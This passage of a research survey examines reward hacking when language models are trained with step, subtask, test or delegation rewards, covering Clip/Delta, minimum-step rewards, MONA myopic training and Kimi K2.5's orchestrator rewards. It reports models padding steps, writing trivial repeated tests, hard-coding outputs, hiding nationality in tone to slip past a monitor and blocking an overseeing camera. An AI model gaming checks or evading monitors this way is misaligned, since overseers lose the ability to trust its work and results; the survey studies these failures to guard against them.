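| Final answer and step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16% |
| Final answer and normalised step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66% |
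| The same, after 5 epochs | 12.36% |
| Final answer and step scores with Clip | 30.30% |
| Final answer and step scores with Delta | 30.68% |
| Final answer and step scores with both | 31.44% |

Training on step scores made the model less accurate than it was before, so this counts as reward hacking even under Laidlaw and colleagues' strict threshold.

Clip and Delta are the two fixes that Gao and colleagues proposed. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score *s* and turns anything above zero into zero:

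$$r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

With a threshold of 0.9, the four good subtasks in the earlier example earn 0 in total and the padded split earns −0.7. The single trivial subtask also earns 0, so the final-answer reward has to distinguish it from the good split.

Delta replaces each score with the difference between it and the next one, and ignores the last step, which the final-answer reward already covers. For *K* steps, the sum collapses:

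$$(s_1 - s_2) + (s_2 - s_3) + \dots + (s_{K-2} - s_{K-1}) + s_{K-1} = s_1$$

The total therefore equals the first step's score, no matter how many steps follow. From any later step onward, the remaining step reward equals that step's score. The model no longer gains by adding steps, but at each point it still earns slightly more for a safe step than for a risky one.

Simpler deterrents did worse. The researchers took correct solutions, added repetition by hand and recalculated the rewards. A fixed penalty per step still ranked solutions padded with nonsense or repeated steps above the originals. In the running example, a penalty of 0.5 leaves a net gain of 0.49 on every trivial subtask. Dividing the reward by length also failed when the researchers repeated the last sentence often enough.

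With both fixes, accuracy was less than one point higher than with the final-answer reward alone. Clip and Delta mostly prevented the step scores from doing harm here.

Similar padding appeared in two projects. In *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026), a model that earned a reward for length repeated identical steps or filled the space with blank lines. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that writes critiques and earns reward when they match human ones. At first the reward measured only how many of the human points the critiques covered, so the model wrote far too many. The researchers switched to F1, a score that also falls when a model produces too much that doesn't match. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques instead, and its step reward rose while its final-answer reward fell. A score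 like F1 can penalize excess only if the grader recognizes it, so the researchers then told the grader to check for repetition first.

### Rewarding the weakest step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blamed the sum itself and replaced it with the minimum. Under their rule, every step up to the weakest one earns the lowest score in the solution, and later steps earn nothing. In practice they approximate this by reweighting the scores:

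$$s_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-s_j/T}}\; s_i$$

where *T* is 0.1. In the padded split, the wrong subtask receives more than 99% of the weight, so the reweighted scores add up to about 0.20.

One of their training examples is a nine-step solution with mistakes, in which the first three steps only plan and the other six do the calculation. With the sum, the planning steps had advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, while all six calculation steps had negative advantages. Training on such examples taught the model to plan without solving anything. With the minimum, all nine advantages were negative, and the first wrong step had the lowest, at −0.32.

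The main comparison used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 39.5% on five sets of mathematics problems before training. Training with summed step scores collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the average had fallen to about 30%. Training with the minimum step score reached 49.3% without any final-answer reward, compared with 48.3% for the final-answer reward alone. Combining the two reached 53.3%, with reference answers for only a tenth of the 8,000 training problems. On one of the tests, the versions with step scores matched the accuracy of final-answer training in about 30% as many training steps, which is good evidence that step scores speed up learning.

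The combined version's lead is less impressive than it looks, because a single test with 40 problems accounts for 4.5 of its 5 points over final-answer training. Averaged over the other four tests, the three versions are within a point of each other. However, the combined version also came first with two other starting models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points.

Using the minimum step score as the reward delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In every run that used only step scores, the model eventually avoided weak steps by writing only "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all, which is the single trivial subtask from the table. In the main experiment, this began at training step 270. The grader scores each line using only the text up to that point, so its score for the first line can't reflect that no solution follows.

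Reference answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this, but not every kind of padding. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in another run, training collapsed at step 365. Just before that, the model began producing long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer, and the answer checker accepted them. Giving these solutions no reward made little difference, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the repetition detector missed.

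They also saw the opposite problem. One version subtracted an average score for each step in a solution, which penalized longer solutions more heavily. The model responded by putting its whole solution into one step. A decomposer could do the same by handing over the whole problem as a single subtask.

The number of steps can also change for reasons other than gaming. After training with step rewards in *ExpRL* (2026), many solutions contained only one marked step or none. *ExpRL* attributes this mainly to a separate length penalty, since a related model trained without it kept a much wider range of step counts.

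### From reasoning steps to subtasks

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on a reasoning model, lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. Single steps in general reasoning are hard to define. They are also hard to check for correctness, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are expensive. Finally, a learned grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra compute and complicates the process.

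The first reason matters less for a decomposer, because its subtasks are already separate pieces of text. The second fully applies, because the subtasks have no reference answers. The third is the main lesson of the experiments above, but "inevitably" is too strong for training that also rewards final answers, since Gao and colleagues trained for five epochs with bounded step scores and saw no collapse.

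Some of these tricks would be easier to stop in a separate decomposer. A grader can read the whole list of subtasks before scoring any of them, so "Thank you." should not fool it, and developers can limit the number of subtasks. But avoiding hard work may be easier for a decomposer than for a model that writes its own steps, which has to get them right. If the decomposer's reward depends on the solver's answers, it can write questions that the solver can easily answer. None of these experiments trained a separate decomposer, so they show which rewards can be exploited but not how quickly a decomposer would exploit them.

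They do show that a grader can be good at choosing between finished answers and still be a poor training reward. The grader in *Stop Summation* raised accuracy on MATH from 42.4% to 62.6% by picking the best of 1,024 answers from another model, which had not learned to raise the grader's scores.

### Gaming without a sum

An experiment by Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), reported in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, suggests that replacing the sum is not enough. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers with software tools. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each turn (one action by the agent). The algorithm compared each score only with scores for the same turn in other attempts at the task, so extra turns did not add to a total. It then added half of the result to the advantage from the finished edit.

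The agent still learned to drag out its work. It inspected more of the film, which can be useful, but often never committed to an edit. The table shows results on 81 tasks from films it had not trained on.

| Reward | Overall score | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off by the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.284 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Finished edit only | 0.413 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
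| Finished edit and turn scores, fixed weight | 0.334 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Finished edit and turn scores, fading to zero | 0.447 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

The researchers used a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge finished edits, but disagreement between judges does not fully explain the fall in quality. Scores also fell on one type of task, selecting shots, where a formula compared the agent's choice with the real trailer. The score was 0.821 with the reward for the finished edit alone and 0.482 with fixed-weight turn scores, well below the untrained model's 0.657.

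Their remedy was to phase out the turn scores during training. They kept the weight at 0.5 for 20 updates, lowered it to zero over the next 10, and scored only the finished edit for the last 20. Almost all of the benefit came from the longest type of task, which averaged more than 60 turns. Its score rose from 0.201 to 0.293. On the other three types, the average score was 0.568 with fading turn scores and 0.559 without any.

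This makes sense, because long attempts mix good and bad turns, and a single reward for the result gives no way to distinguish them. It also suggests that developers should score subtasks mainly when problems are long. But Zhao and colleagues chose when to fade the scores after watching the fixed-weight run fail, so another task would need its own schedule. They also appear to have trained each version only once.

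In this experiment, in *Stop Summation*, and in the work on critiques, the step reward kept rising while the reward for the result fell. Developers can watch for this warning sign during training if they can score the results of at least some problems independently.

### Penalizing only confirmed errors

Another defence is to stop paying for good subtasks altogether. Diao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HIPIF*, train a single model to set itself subgoals and carry them out in simulated households and science laboratories, which it controls by text. Completing the task earns 10. A step can lose 0.1 for each of these faults:

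- the subgoal names no object or place that exists in the environment;
- the task succeeds, but a subgoal ends with a failed action, for which the environment returns a message such as "Nothing happens";
- the same action produces the same observation for the third time within a subgoal;
- the output lacks the required format.

A program checks all of this, so there is no model grader to mislead. Extra subgoals add nothing to the score, and a step can score at most 10, the reward for success.

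The penalties can have a large effect even though they are tiny beside that 10, because the algorithm compares each step's score with those of other steps from the same task and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose every attempt succeeds and 10 of 100 steps have a fault. The mean score is 9.99 and the standard deviation is 0.03, so a faulty step has an advantage of −3. If half of the steps belong to failed attempts, the standard deviation is about 5 and the same fault changes the advantage by only 0.02. The penalties therefore matter most when the attempts all succeed or all fail, and in those cases a reward based only on the final answer provides no training signal.

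Diao and colleagues tested the effect by training without the penalties for subgoals and their execution. The table shows success rates for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

| Environment | 3B, with penalties | 3B, without | 7B, with penalties | 7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household) | 96.1% | 90.3% | 99.2% | 91.4% |
| VirtualHome (household) | 63.3% | 57.9% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
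| ScienceWorld (laboratory) | 64.8% | 57.0% | 71.5% | 69.2% |

The penalties helped in all six comparisons. They also cut the average number of steps in ALFWorld from 20.7 to 16.5, so the model was not adding unnecessary steps. The researchers chose penalties partly to reduce the risk of reward hacking, but they did not compare them with a reward for good subgoals, so it isn't clear how much safer the penalties are.

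Some loopholes remain. A pointless subgoal passes the first check if it mentions any real object. The count of repeated actions resets with each subgoal, so a model could escape that penalty by renaming its subgoal and repeating the same action. It would gain little, because it would avoid losing at most 0.1.

The larger limitation is that this approach needs an environment that reports errors. If a solver miscounts the multiples of 3, it gets no message like "Nothing happens" unless the developers write a check for that mistake.

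### Tying subtask rewards to the final answer

Developers can also make subtask rewards depend on the result of the whole task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, gives the example of web agents that earn a reward for each step and keep filling in form fields without ever submitting the form. Rewarding steps only when the whole task succeeds stops this.

But such a gate still rewards padding when the final answer is correct. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 plus a tenth of the summed subtask scores. With the four good subtasks, the reward is 1.36. If the decomposer adds eleven trivial ones and the answer is still correct, the reward rises to 2.45. The subtask total therefore needs a limit too, such as the minimum or Clip.

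A gate also removes the subtask scores when they would be most useful. If every attempt at a hard problem fails, every reward is zero, just as with a final-answer reward alone. *What Broke & Why* therefore recommends always applying penalties for structure and safety, and rewards for verified progress. Only extras such as rewards for efficiency should depend on success, and only loosely while the model still fails often.

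Petcu, Kanoulas and de Rijke (2026), in *SubSearch*, reversed the gate. Their model answers questions by writing search queries, and it can split a question into up to three subqueries at a time. In the best version, the subquery rewards count only if the final answer is wrong:

$$r = R_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,(1 - R_{\text{answer}}) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\bar a + \bar d) + r_{\text{format}}$$

*R*<sub>answer</sub> is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The weight β rises when the model has been failing and falls when it has been succeeding. *ā* is the average similarity in meaning between each subquery and the top three documents it retrieves. *d̄* measures the quality of the split. Half of it measures how well the subqueries together match the original question, and the other half is higher when each subquery is relevant to the question but different from the others.

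For example, suppose two subqueries each have a similarity of 0.7 to the question and 0.3 to each other. The first half of the score is then a similarity of about 0.87, and the second half is 0.7 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.49, for an average of 0.68. Two exact copies of the question score 1 and 0, for an average of 0.5. The formula penalizes repetition, but copying the question still gets most of the score that a sensible split gets.

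Because these terms are averages, writing more subqueries doesn't automatically raise them. As long as the subquery part stays below 1, a correct answer with clumsy subqueries scores higher than a wrong answer with perfect ones. An earlier version of the reward used a weighted sum, which penalized correct answers if their subqueries scored badly.

They compared the methods on HotpotQA, whose questions usually need several facts, and Natural Questions (NQ), whose questions mostly need one. The figures are the share of exactly correct answers after 400 training steps. The first three rows compare individual rewards, and the last three compare ways of combining them.

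| Reward | HotpotQA | NQ |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 30.5% | 44.3% |
| Match between subqueries and documents | 35.6% | 42.0% |
| Quality of the split | 34.5% | 40.9% |
| Weighted sum | 26.9% | 39.4% |
| Subquery rewards only if the answer is wrong | 28.2% | 40.8% |
| The same, with a changing weight | 35.1% | 42.5% |

Petcu and colleagues found that subquery rewards helped when questions needed splitting but hurt when they didn't. The model may have learned to split simple questions because doing so increased its reward, but they did not test for gaming, and the figures seem to come from single runs.

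The reversed gate has its own weakness on questions that every attempt gets wrong. Only the subquery similarity and format rewards differ between those attempts, and the algorithm scales the differences up to full-sized advantages, so the model trains entirely on those two rewards. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design for a mathematics problem and adds a safeguard against repeated steps. A correct answer earns a base reward of 1 regardless of its steps, most wrong answers earn a step score, and a wrong answer that repeats earlier steps loses 0.3. The safeguard depends on how reliably a model grader spots the repetition.

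Scoring against reference subtasks limits inflation more firmly. *GlobalRAG* (2025) adds up the scores of subgoals that match a reference plan and divides by the number of subgoals in that plan. Subgoals that don't match earn nothing, so eleven trivial subtasks would earn nothing. But the unusual split that adds the numbers from 34 to 66 and triples the result would probably earn nothing either, because it matches none of the four textbook subtasks.

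### How easily model graders are fooled

For many tasks, only a model can grade the subtasks, so it matters how often that model makes mistakes a decomposer can exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit a grader's weaknesses. The graders preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average. Some tricks worked far more often, such as one called hedge stripping, where one grader preferred the good answer only 21.4% of the time. Larger graders were not reliably better.

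These graders judged whole answers, so the figures may not apply to subtasks. The figures also understate the danger in training, where the decomposer gets many attempts. A trick that fools the grader one time in five will succeed at least once in eight independent attempts about 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸), and training then makes the successful version more common.

Graders that reason before they score may be harder to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that training against non-reasoning graders led to severe reward hacking. With reasoning graders, scores from a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, rose along with the training reward. This is encouraging, but the stronger judge is also a language model, so the trained models may have learned to produce outputs that both the grader and the judge overrate.

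A grader from the same model family as the decomposer could be a particular risk. Models that share training data may share blind spots, so the grader may approve a bad subtask for the same reason the decomposer proposed it. Gao and colleagues used the same starting model for both the grader and the model being trained, and Cheng and colleagues did so in their main comparison. Both saw severe hacking, but neither tried a grader from another family, so we can't tell from their results whether the shared origin made it worse. Using different families isn't enough to prevent hacking, since it also occurred with the film-editing agent, a Qwen model graded by a Gemini model.

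Retraining the grader as the decomposer changes is the most direct response, and Cheng and colleagues call it essential for future work. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets this up as a game in which one model changes correct steps into subtly wrong ones and the grader learns to catch them. This should help against wrong subtasks that look right. It would not teach the grader to reject correct subtasks that are not needed for the sum, such as "Is 102 divisible by 3?", unless the training data also included subtasks of that kind.

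## Letting the decomposer write its subtasks' tests

Many subtasks have no trusted check, so developers may ask the decomposer to write one. For a coding subtask, it can write unit tests, which are short programs that compare a function's outputs with expected values. For other work, it can write acceptance criteria or a rubric, which is a list of points for a grader to score. If the decomposer's reward then depends on whether later steps pass these checks, it gains reward by making them easy to pass.

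Suppose a subtask asks for a function that adds up the multiples of 3 from *a* to *b*, including both ends. The decomposer writes a single test, and the solver writes a program that passes it:

```python
def test():                            # written by the decomposer
    assert sum_multiples(4, 5) == 0

def sum_multiples(a, b):               # written by the solver
    return 0
```

The test is correct, since neither 4 nor 5 is a multiple of 3. A grader that checks tests only for correctness would give it full marks. But the program also returns 0 for the range from 100 to 200, where the correct answer is 4,950.

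Testing an empty range alongside other cases is reasonable, and a model can write a weak test by mistake. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), a model writes tests before the code and then refines both, and many of the remaining failures come from tests that miss hidden defects. Weak tests become reward hacking when training leads the model to write more of them because they are easy to pass.

### Tests first, then code

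Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) ran the most direct experiment in *MONA*, training Gemini 1.5 Flash to write tests and then code. The model received a short Python problem and wrote ten tests for it, then saw the problem again with those tests and wrote the program. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Each problem also had 10 to 20 reference tests, which did not count toward the reward.

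A frozen copy of the model scored the tests. It gave a test 1 if the input was valid and the expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 otherwise. This score, plus small terms for format and number of tests, counted for a tenth as much as the reward for the code. The reward for the code was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character. Neither reward measured how many of the possible cases the tests covered.

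Farquhar and colleagues compared two ways of training on these same rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with its own reward and everything that follows. Myopic training credits each step only with an immediate judgement of that step. The name MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful a step will be later, made without seeing what actually happens. For step *i* of *T*, the two quantities to maximise are

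$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} r_j\right] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}$$

where *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and *r*<sup>A</sup> is the approval. In the coding experiment, the score for the tests serves as the approval.

The table shows the difference with invented scores, leaving out the small terms and the length penalty.

| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
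|---|---|---|
| Score for the tests, times 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.090 |
| Share of the tests that the code passes | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Credit for the tests in ordinary training | 0.795 | 1.090 |
| Credit for the tests in myopic training | 0.095 | 0.090 |

### What the two versions learned

After 300 to 400 training steps, both versions wrote better programs, but their tests had begun to differ. One problem asked for a function that capitalizes the first and last letter of every word. The ordinary version tested it only on single words and an empty string. The myopic version also tested it on whole sentences, single letters and a string containing only a space.

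After about 500 steps, the ordinary version was hacking its reward heavily. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Because that list is already in order, its program could pass by returning the input unchanged. The myopic version simply called Python's sorting function. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the length penalty encouraged the exploit, although leaving out the sorting call saves only eight characters, which adds 0.016 to the reward. Later, the ordinary version converged on ten copies of one test and a program that returns a constant.

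Across ten runs of each version, the ordinary one earned more reward but did worse on the reference tests. The paper plots these scores but doesn't give their final values, so the size of the gap is hard to state. Both versions tried weak tests during training, so lack of exposure doesn't explain why the myopic version avoided them.

Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers artificially made room for improvement by telling it to act as a bad programmer. Without that instruction, Gemini still learned the exploit from ordinary training but had nothing new to learn from myopic training. The experiment is therefore better evidence about incentives than about how much myopic training would improve a real coding model. Lindner, a co-author, later said he most wanted to see a more realistic demonstration.

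Two other environments showed the same contrast with different exploits. In one, the model summarizes a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the correct decision and cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Myopic training scored roughly 0.4. Ordinary training scored higher because the model described the same finances more harshly for English applicants than for Welsh ones, then used the tone to decide. A monitor that looked for references to nationality found almost nothing to penalize.

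The other environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4 × 4 grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. Each box earns a reward of 1, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent learned to block the camera and push in both boxes under ordinary training, while under myopic training it learned to push in one.

### Why myopic training should help

Some exploits need only one step, such as a program that hard-codes the expected outputs. MONA targets exploits in which at least two steps are needed together and neither is enough by itself, like a weak test followed by a program that only passes that test. The argument runs as follows:

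1. Training makes a step more common only if it receives more credit than the alternatives.
2. Myopic training gives a step no credit for later rewards.
3. The approval reflects how good the step looks, not what happens after it.
4. To the approver, preparing an exploit looks no better than an honest step.

Training therefore gives the model no reason to prepare an exploit. For this to hold, the approver only has to avoid rating ten copies of one test above ten different tests. The main advantage is that the approver doesn't have to recognise the exploit.

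Farquhar and colleagues prove a formal version of the claim about incentives, using a diagram of which actions, states and rewards affect which others. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path in the diagram runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward the agent is trained to maximise. Such paths run through every later state and reward in ordinary training, but end at the current step in myopic training.

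Even if the decomposer has no incentive to write weak tests, it may also have no incentive to avoid them. Filan (2025) raised this objection with Lindner in episode 43 of the AXRP podcast. If the grader checks only correctness, the test with 4 and 5 scores as well as a demanding one, and trivial tests are also the shortest to write. Lindner replied that the model's initial habits would then determine which tests it writes. He also thought that the grader, though told to check correctness, had probably favored more comprehensive tests. The team never tried rewarding correctness alone.

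The main comparison still holds, because both versions had the same grader and only the ordinary one learned the exploit. But it is unclear how well myopic training would have done with a strictly literal grader. If a model already writes weak tests, training will remove the habit only if the approver scores them lower. This can work, at least in Camera Dropbox, where myopic training started with an agent that always blocked the camera and taught it to stop. Approval there came from an ideal policy that pushes in only one box.

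### When the approval depends on the outcome

The third premise rules out a common way of scoring subtasks, which is to run the rest of the process and check the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications by having a frozen model make a decision from each summary and using the result as approval for the summary. The exploit came back, as the trained model learned to convey nationality through tone and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone.

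Many decomposers train on the results of a frozen solver and can learn to exploit the solver's existing tendencies. If the decomposer also writes the tests, a reward based on how often a frozen solver passes them would favor weak tests from the start.

Predictions of the outcome can cause the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a prediction market on the loan decisions. Traders might notice the hidden signal in a summary and correctly predict a high reward, without anyone telling the overseer that the reward would come from an exploit. Filan concluded that an approver is dangerous when it knows enough to foresee a high score but not enough to see what is wrong with it. Lindner agreed, but thought this combination would be rare when a person judges the steps directly.

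Filan also raised Richard Ngo's 2020 objection that a person who judges a step by where they think it will lead can be wrong, so even myopic training could reward a bad long-term plan. Lindner accepted that such a plan could score well, but thought training was unlikely to produce it, because each small move toward it would also have to look good.

### What myopic training costs

A myopic decomposer depends heavily on its approver because its step isn't trained on the final-answer reward, which usually helps keep subtask scores from being gamed. If the approver accepts a split that stops after finding 102 and 198, no later reward corrects the mistake. Developers therefore have to choose between a decomposer that may exploit later rewards and one that can't learn from them.

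The approver doesn't need to invent the split. Farquhar and colleagues recommend asking how useful a step looks if the agent carries on from there, rather than whether the overseer could finish the plan alone. A person who expected the four textbook subtasks could still, after a moment's thought, approve of adding the numbers from 34 to 66 and tripling the result. In the idealized case where the approval exactly measures how well an expert would do from the resulting position, the myopic agent is guaranteed to earn at least as much reward as the expert.

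But some good plans make sense only afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues write that AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn this way. Filan was less sure, because the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval to measure how far it could surpass the amateur. This would be a useful test, since the coding experiment had no brilliant but puzzling strategies for this kind of training to miss.

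Allowing a little planning is not always a safe compromise, because a longer horizon usually improves the result but can also make it worse. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which one path has rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another has rewards of −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends with a total of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with −91.

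Replacing a perfect approver with a learned one is also difficult. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, did this in the grid environment, using simple classifiers to predict whether a move leads to intended or hacking behavior. The table compares the best of these runs with the original results, which Heath took from released data instead of retraining.

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behavior |
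|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| Myopic, perfect approver | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| Myopic, best learned approver | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to exploit it. Heath also trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million originally, and ran most versions only once. Longer training could improve the agent or bring the hacking back. The study did not cover the coding experiment.

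### Exploits that fit in one step

Myopic training doesn't stop the solver from cheating on the tests it is given. If a test uses the sum from 100 to 200, the program can check for exactly those inputs and return the expected answer. The model in the coding experiment sometimes did this. The length penalty discouraged it, since ten such checks of 40 characters each would reduce the reward by 0.8, nearly as much as the reward for passing every test. But the same penalty increases the incentive to write ten copies of one test, because the program then needs to handle only one case.

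This habit doesn't require special training. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) found that models shown a test suite fitted their code to it even when told not to. In one example, a model without the tests organized its program into four reusable functions. Models that had the tests tended to focus on passing them rather than on writing reusable code. Developers can reduce this by hiding some tests from the solver, but this doesn't help if the hidden tests are as weak as the visible ones.

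The protection also depends on how much counts as one step. If a decomposer writes the subtasks, their tests and the code in a single response with a single reward, the whole exploit happens within one step and myopic training can't prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. For a decomposer, this means scoring the tests before any code is written. In early 2025 they did not recommend MONA for current systems, because developers could still notice most reward hacking and correct the reward.

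### Training test writers and code writers together

Where reference tests exist, the simplest way for developers to discourage weak self-written tests is to give those tests no reward and grade the code with hidden reference tests. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes how this changed one model's tests. A task required default values to work in both named and anonymous functions. Before training, the model wrote code that handled only anonymous functions and tested only those. After training with a hidden grader, it began with the named example in the specification and then looked for cases that might show it had misread the requirement. With this grading, the model gains no reward from writing a weak test, but a demanding test can help it find and fix mistakes before its code is graded. This is one illustrative task, but the change is the opposite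 of what ordinary training produced in the MONA experiment.

A second approach rewards the tests for separating correct programs from wrong ones. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a system called CURE trains one model to write both programs and tests. The paper warns that rewarding a test whenever all correct programs pass it would encourage trivial tests. CURE instead uses

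$$\mu = p_u(1 - p_{01}) - (1 - p_u)\,p_{00}$$

where *p*<sub>u</sub> is the probability that a test is correct. The other two terms are the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test (*p*<sub>01</sub>) or an incorrect test (*p*<sub>00</sub>).

For a test known to be correct, the reward is the share of wrong programs that fail it. The table applies this to the function that adds up multiples of 3, with two wrong programs. One always returns 0, and the other omits the upper end of the range.

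| Test | Always returns 0 | Leaves out the upper end | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 4 to 5, expect 0 | Passes | Passes | 0 |
| From 100 to 200, expect 4,950 | Fails | Passes | 0.5 |
| From 100 to 198, expect 4,950 | Fails | Fails | 1 |

The middle test misses the second fault because 200 is not a multiple of 3. An incorrect test that expects 0 for the range from 100 to 200 would earn −0.5, because one of the two wrong programs passes it.

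To calculate this reward, CURE runs reference tests to identify which programs are wrong. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review, points out that a method can do without reference programs and still depend on reference answers, as CURE does. CURE therefore can't replace MONA on tasks that have no such tests, which are the tasks the MONA experiment was meant to imitate.

A third approach has separate models write the code and the tests, and gives them opposed rewards. *Code-A1* (2026) argues that a single model doing both can collude with itself by writing trivial tests if it can read the program, but writes generic tests that miss that program's particular bugs if it can't. Code-A1 rewards one model for passing tests and another for exposing defects, so the test writer can read the code without having a reason to write trivial tests. The code-writing models trained this way matched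 or beat models trained on human-annotated tests.

Opposed rewards create a different problem, because a test writer rewarded only when programs fail can gain by writing incorrect tests. For example, a test that expects 5,000 for the sum from 100 to 200 would make every correct program fail. Code-A1 therefore also rewards valid tests. *ATGen* (2025) focuses on keeping the test writer's task difficult. It trains the test writer against programs that pass its current tests but are still wrong, so it has to find subtler faults as it improves.

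A decomposer can't easily serve as the opposing test writer, because it normally gets more reward when its solvers succeed. Developers who want the test writer and solvers to have opposed rewards would have to assign the tests to another model. That model would need enough information about the whole problem to determine what each subtask should achieve.

### Rubrics instead of tests

It is harder to stop a model from gaming rubrics than tests, because a computer can't check an essay by running it against a reference. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), a model writes a rubric and then an answer, and earns reward if the answer satisfies the rubric. The paper acknowledges that the model could raise its score by writing a few trivial criteria. The main safeguard is a second reward for satisfying a reference rubric that the model did not write. This protects the answer better than the rubric, since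 a good answer with a trivial rubric could earn both rewards. The method relies on training rubric-writing and answering together to improve the rubric indirectly.

A rubric can also reward bad answers even when nobody trained its writer to be lenient. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) has models write rubrics for questions that the available evidence can't answer. One rubric gave full credit for reporting a probability of 0.0% when there were no trials of the treatment. To find such flaws, an attacker writes a dishonest answer, and the benchmark checks whether it outscores an honest one. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs flaws in rubrics before reinforcement learning begins. If a decomposer keeps writing new rubrics during training, they would need to be checked repeatedly, because repairing one subtask's rubric doesn't stop the decomposer from writing an easy one for the next.

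## Delegating work only to earn rewards for delegation

An orchestrator decides how many agents to start and what to ask them. Developers want it to delegate because several agents can work at the same time, and each only has to keep track of its own part of a long task. But an orchestrator that has the same tools as its agents can do everything itself, and rewarding it for the final answer may teach it to do so. Some developers therefore reward delegation directly, which lets the orchestrator earn reward by starting agents that contribute nothing.

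### Why orchestrators stop delegating

The Kimi Team at Moonshot AI uses the term "serial collapse" for an orchestrator that settles into working alone even though it could start other agents. Suppose an orchestrator solves 50% of problems alone but only 40% when it delegates, because it hasn't yet learned to write clear assignments. With practice, it would solve 70% by delegating. But training reinforces whatever succeeds more often now, so the orchestrator delegates less and less, and gets too little practice to reach 70%.

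Developers could require a minimum number of subtasks, as Liang and colleagues did, but then the orchestrator has to split even problems that don't need splitting. A reward for starting agents encourages the orchestrator to try delegating without requiring it.

This reward encourages spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator starts many agents without dividing the work meaningfully. To add up the multiples of 3 between 100 and 200, an orchestrator could give each of four agents a quarter of the range. They would report 900, 1,242, 1,308 and 1,500, which add up to 4,950. The orchestrator could instead ask all four agents whether 102 is even and work out the sum itself. A reward based on the number of agents would be the same in both cases.

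Agents that seem wasteful can still be useful. For example, an agent that searches a likely source and finds nothing has ruled that source out. Starting such agents becomes reward hacking when training leads the model to do so more often because it earns reward, even though the results are no better or faster.

### The three rewards in Kimi K2.5

Kimi K2.5's orchestrator can search the web, read pages and run code. It also has one tool that creates an agent with a name and instructions, and another that assigns the agent a task. Several agents can run at once, and each returns a single message when it finishes. The agents are frozen during training. To save compute, the Kimi Team trained the orchestrator with small agents first, then with larger ones.

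The orchestrator's reward for a task *x* and solution *y* is

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x, y)$$

The first term rewards starting agents, to prevent serial collapse. The second measures the rate at which agents finish their assigned subtasks, to prevent spurious parallelism. The last measures the success and quality of the overall result. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero over training, so only the result counts by the end.

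The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes the first term as a reward for genuine speedup. Under the Kimi Team's definition, however, the term rewards starting agents, so a model can more easily earn it without saving any time.

The finish rate should deter an orchestrator from starting agents with impossible or half-formed assignments. The Kimi Team also expects it to guide the orchestrator toward "valid and effective decompositions", but this doesn't follow, because a subtask can be easy to finish and still be pointless, such as checking whether 102 is even.

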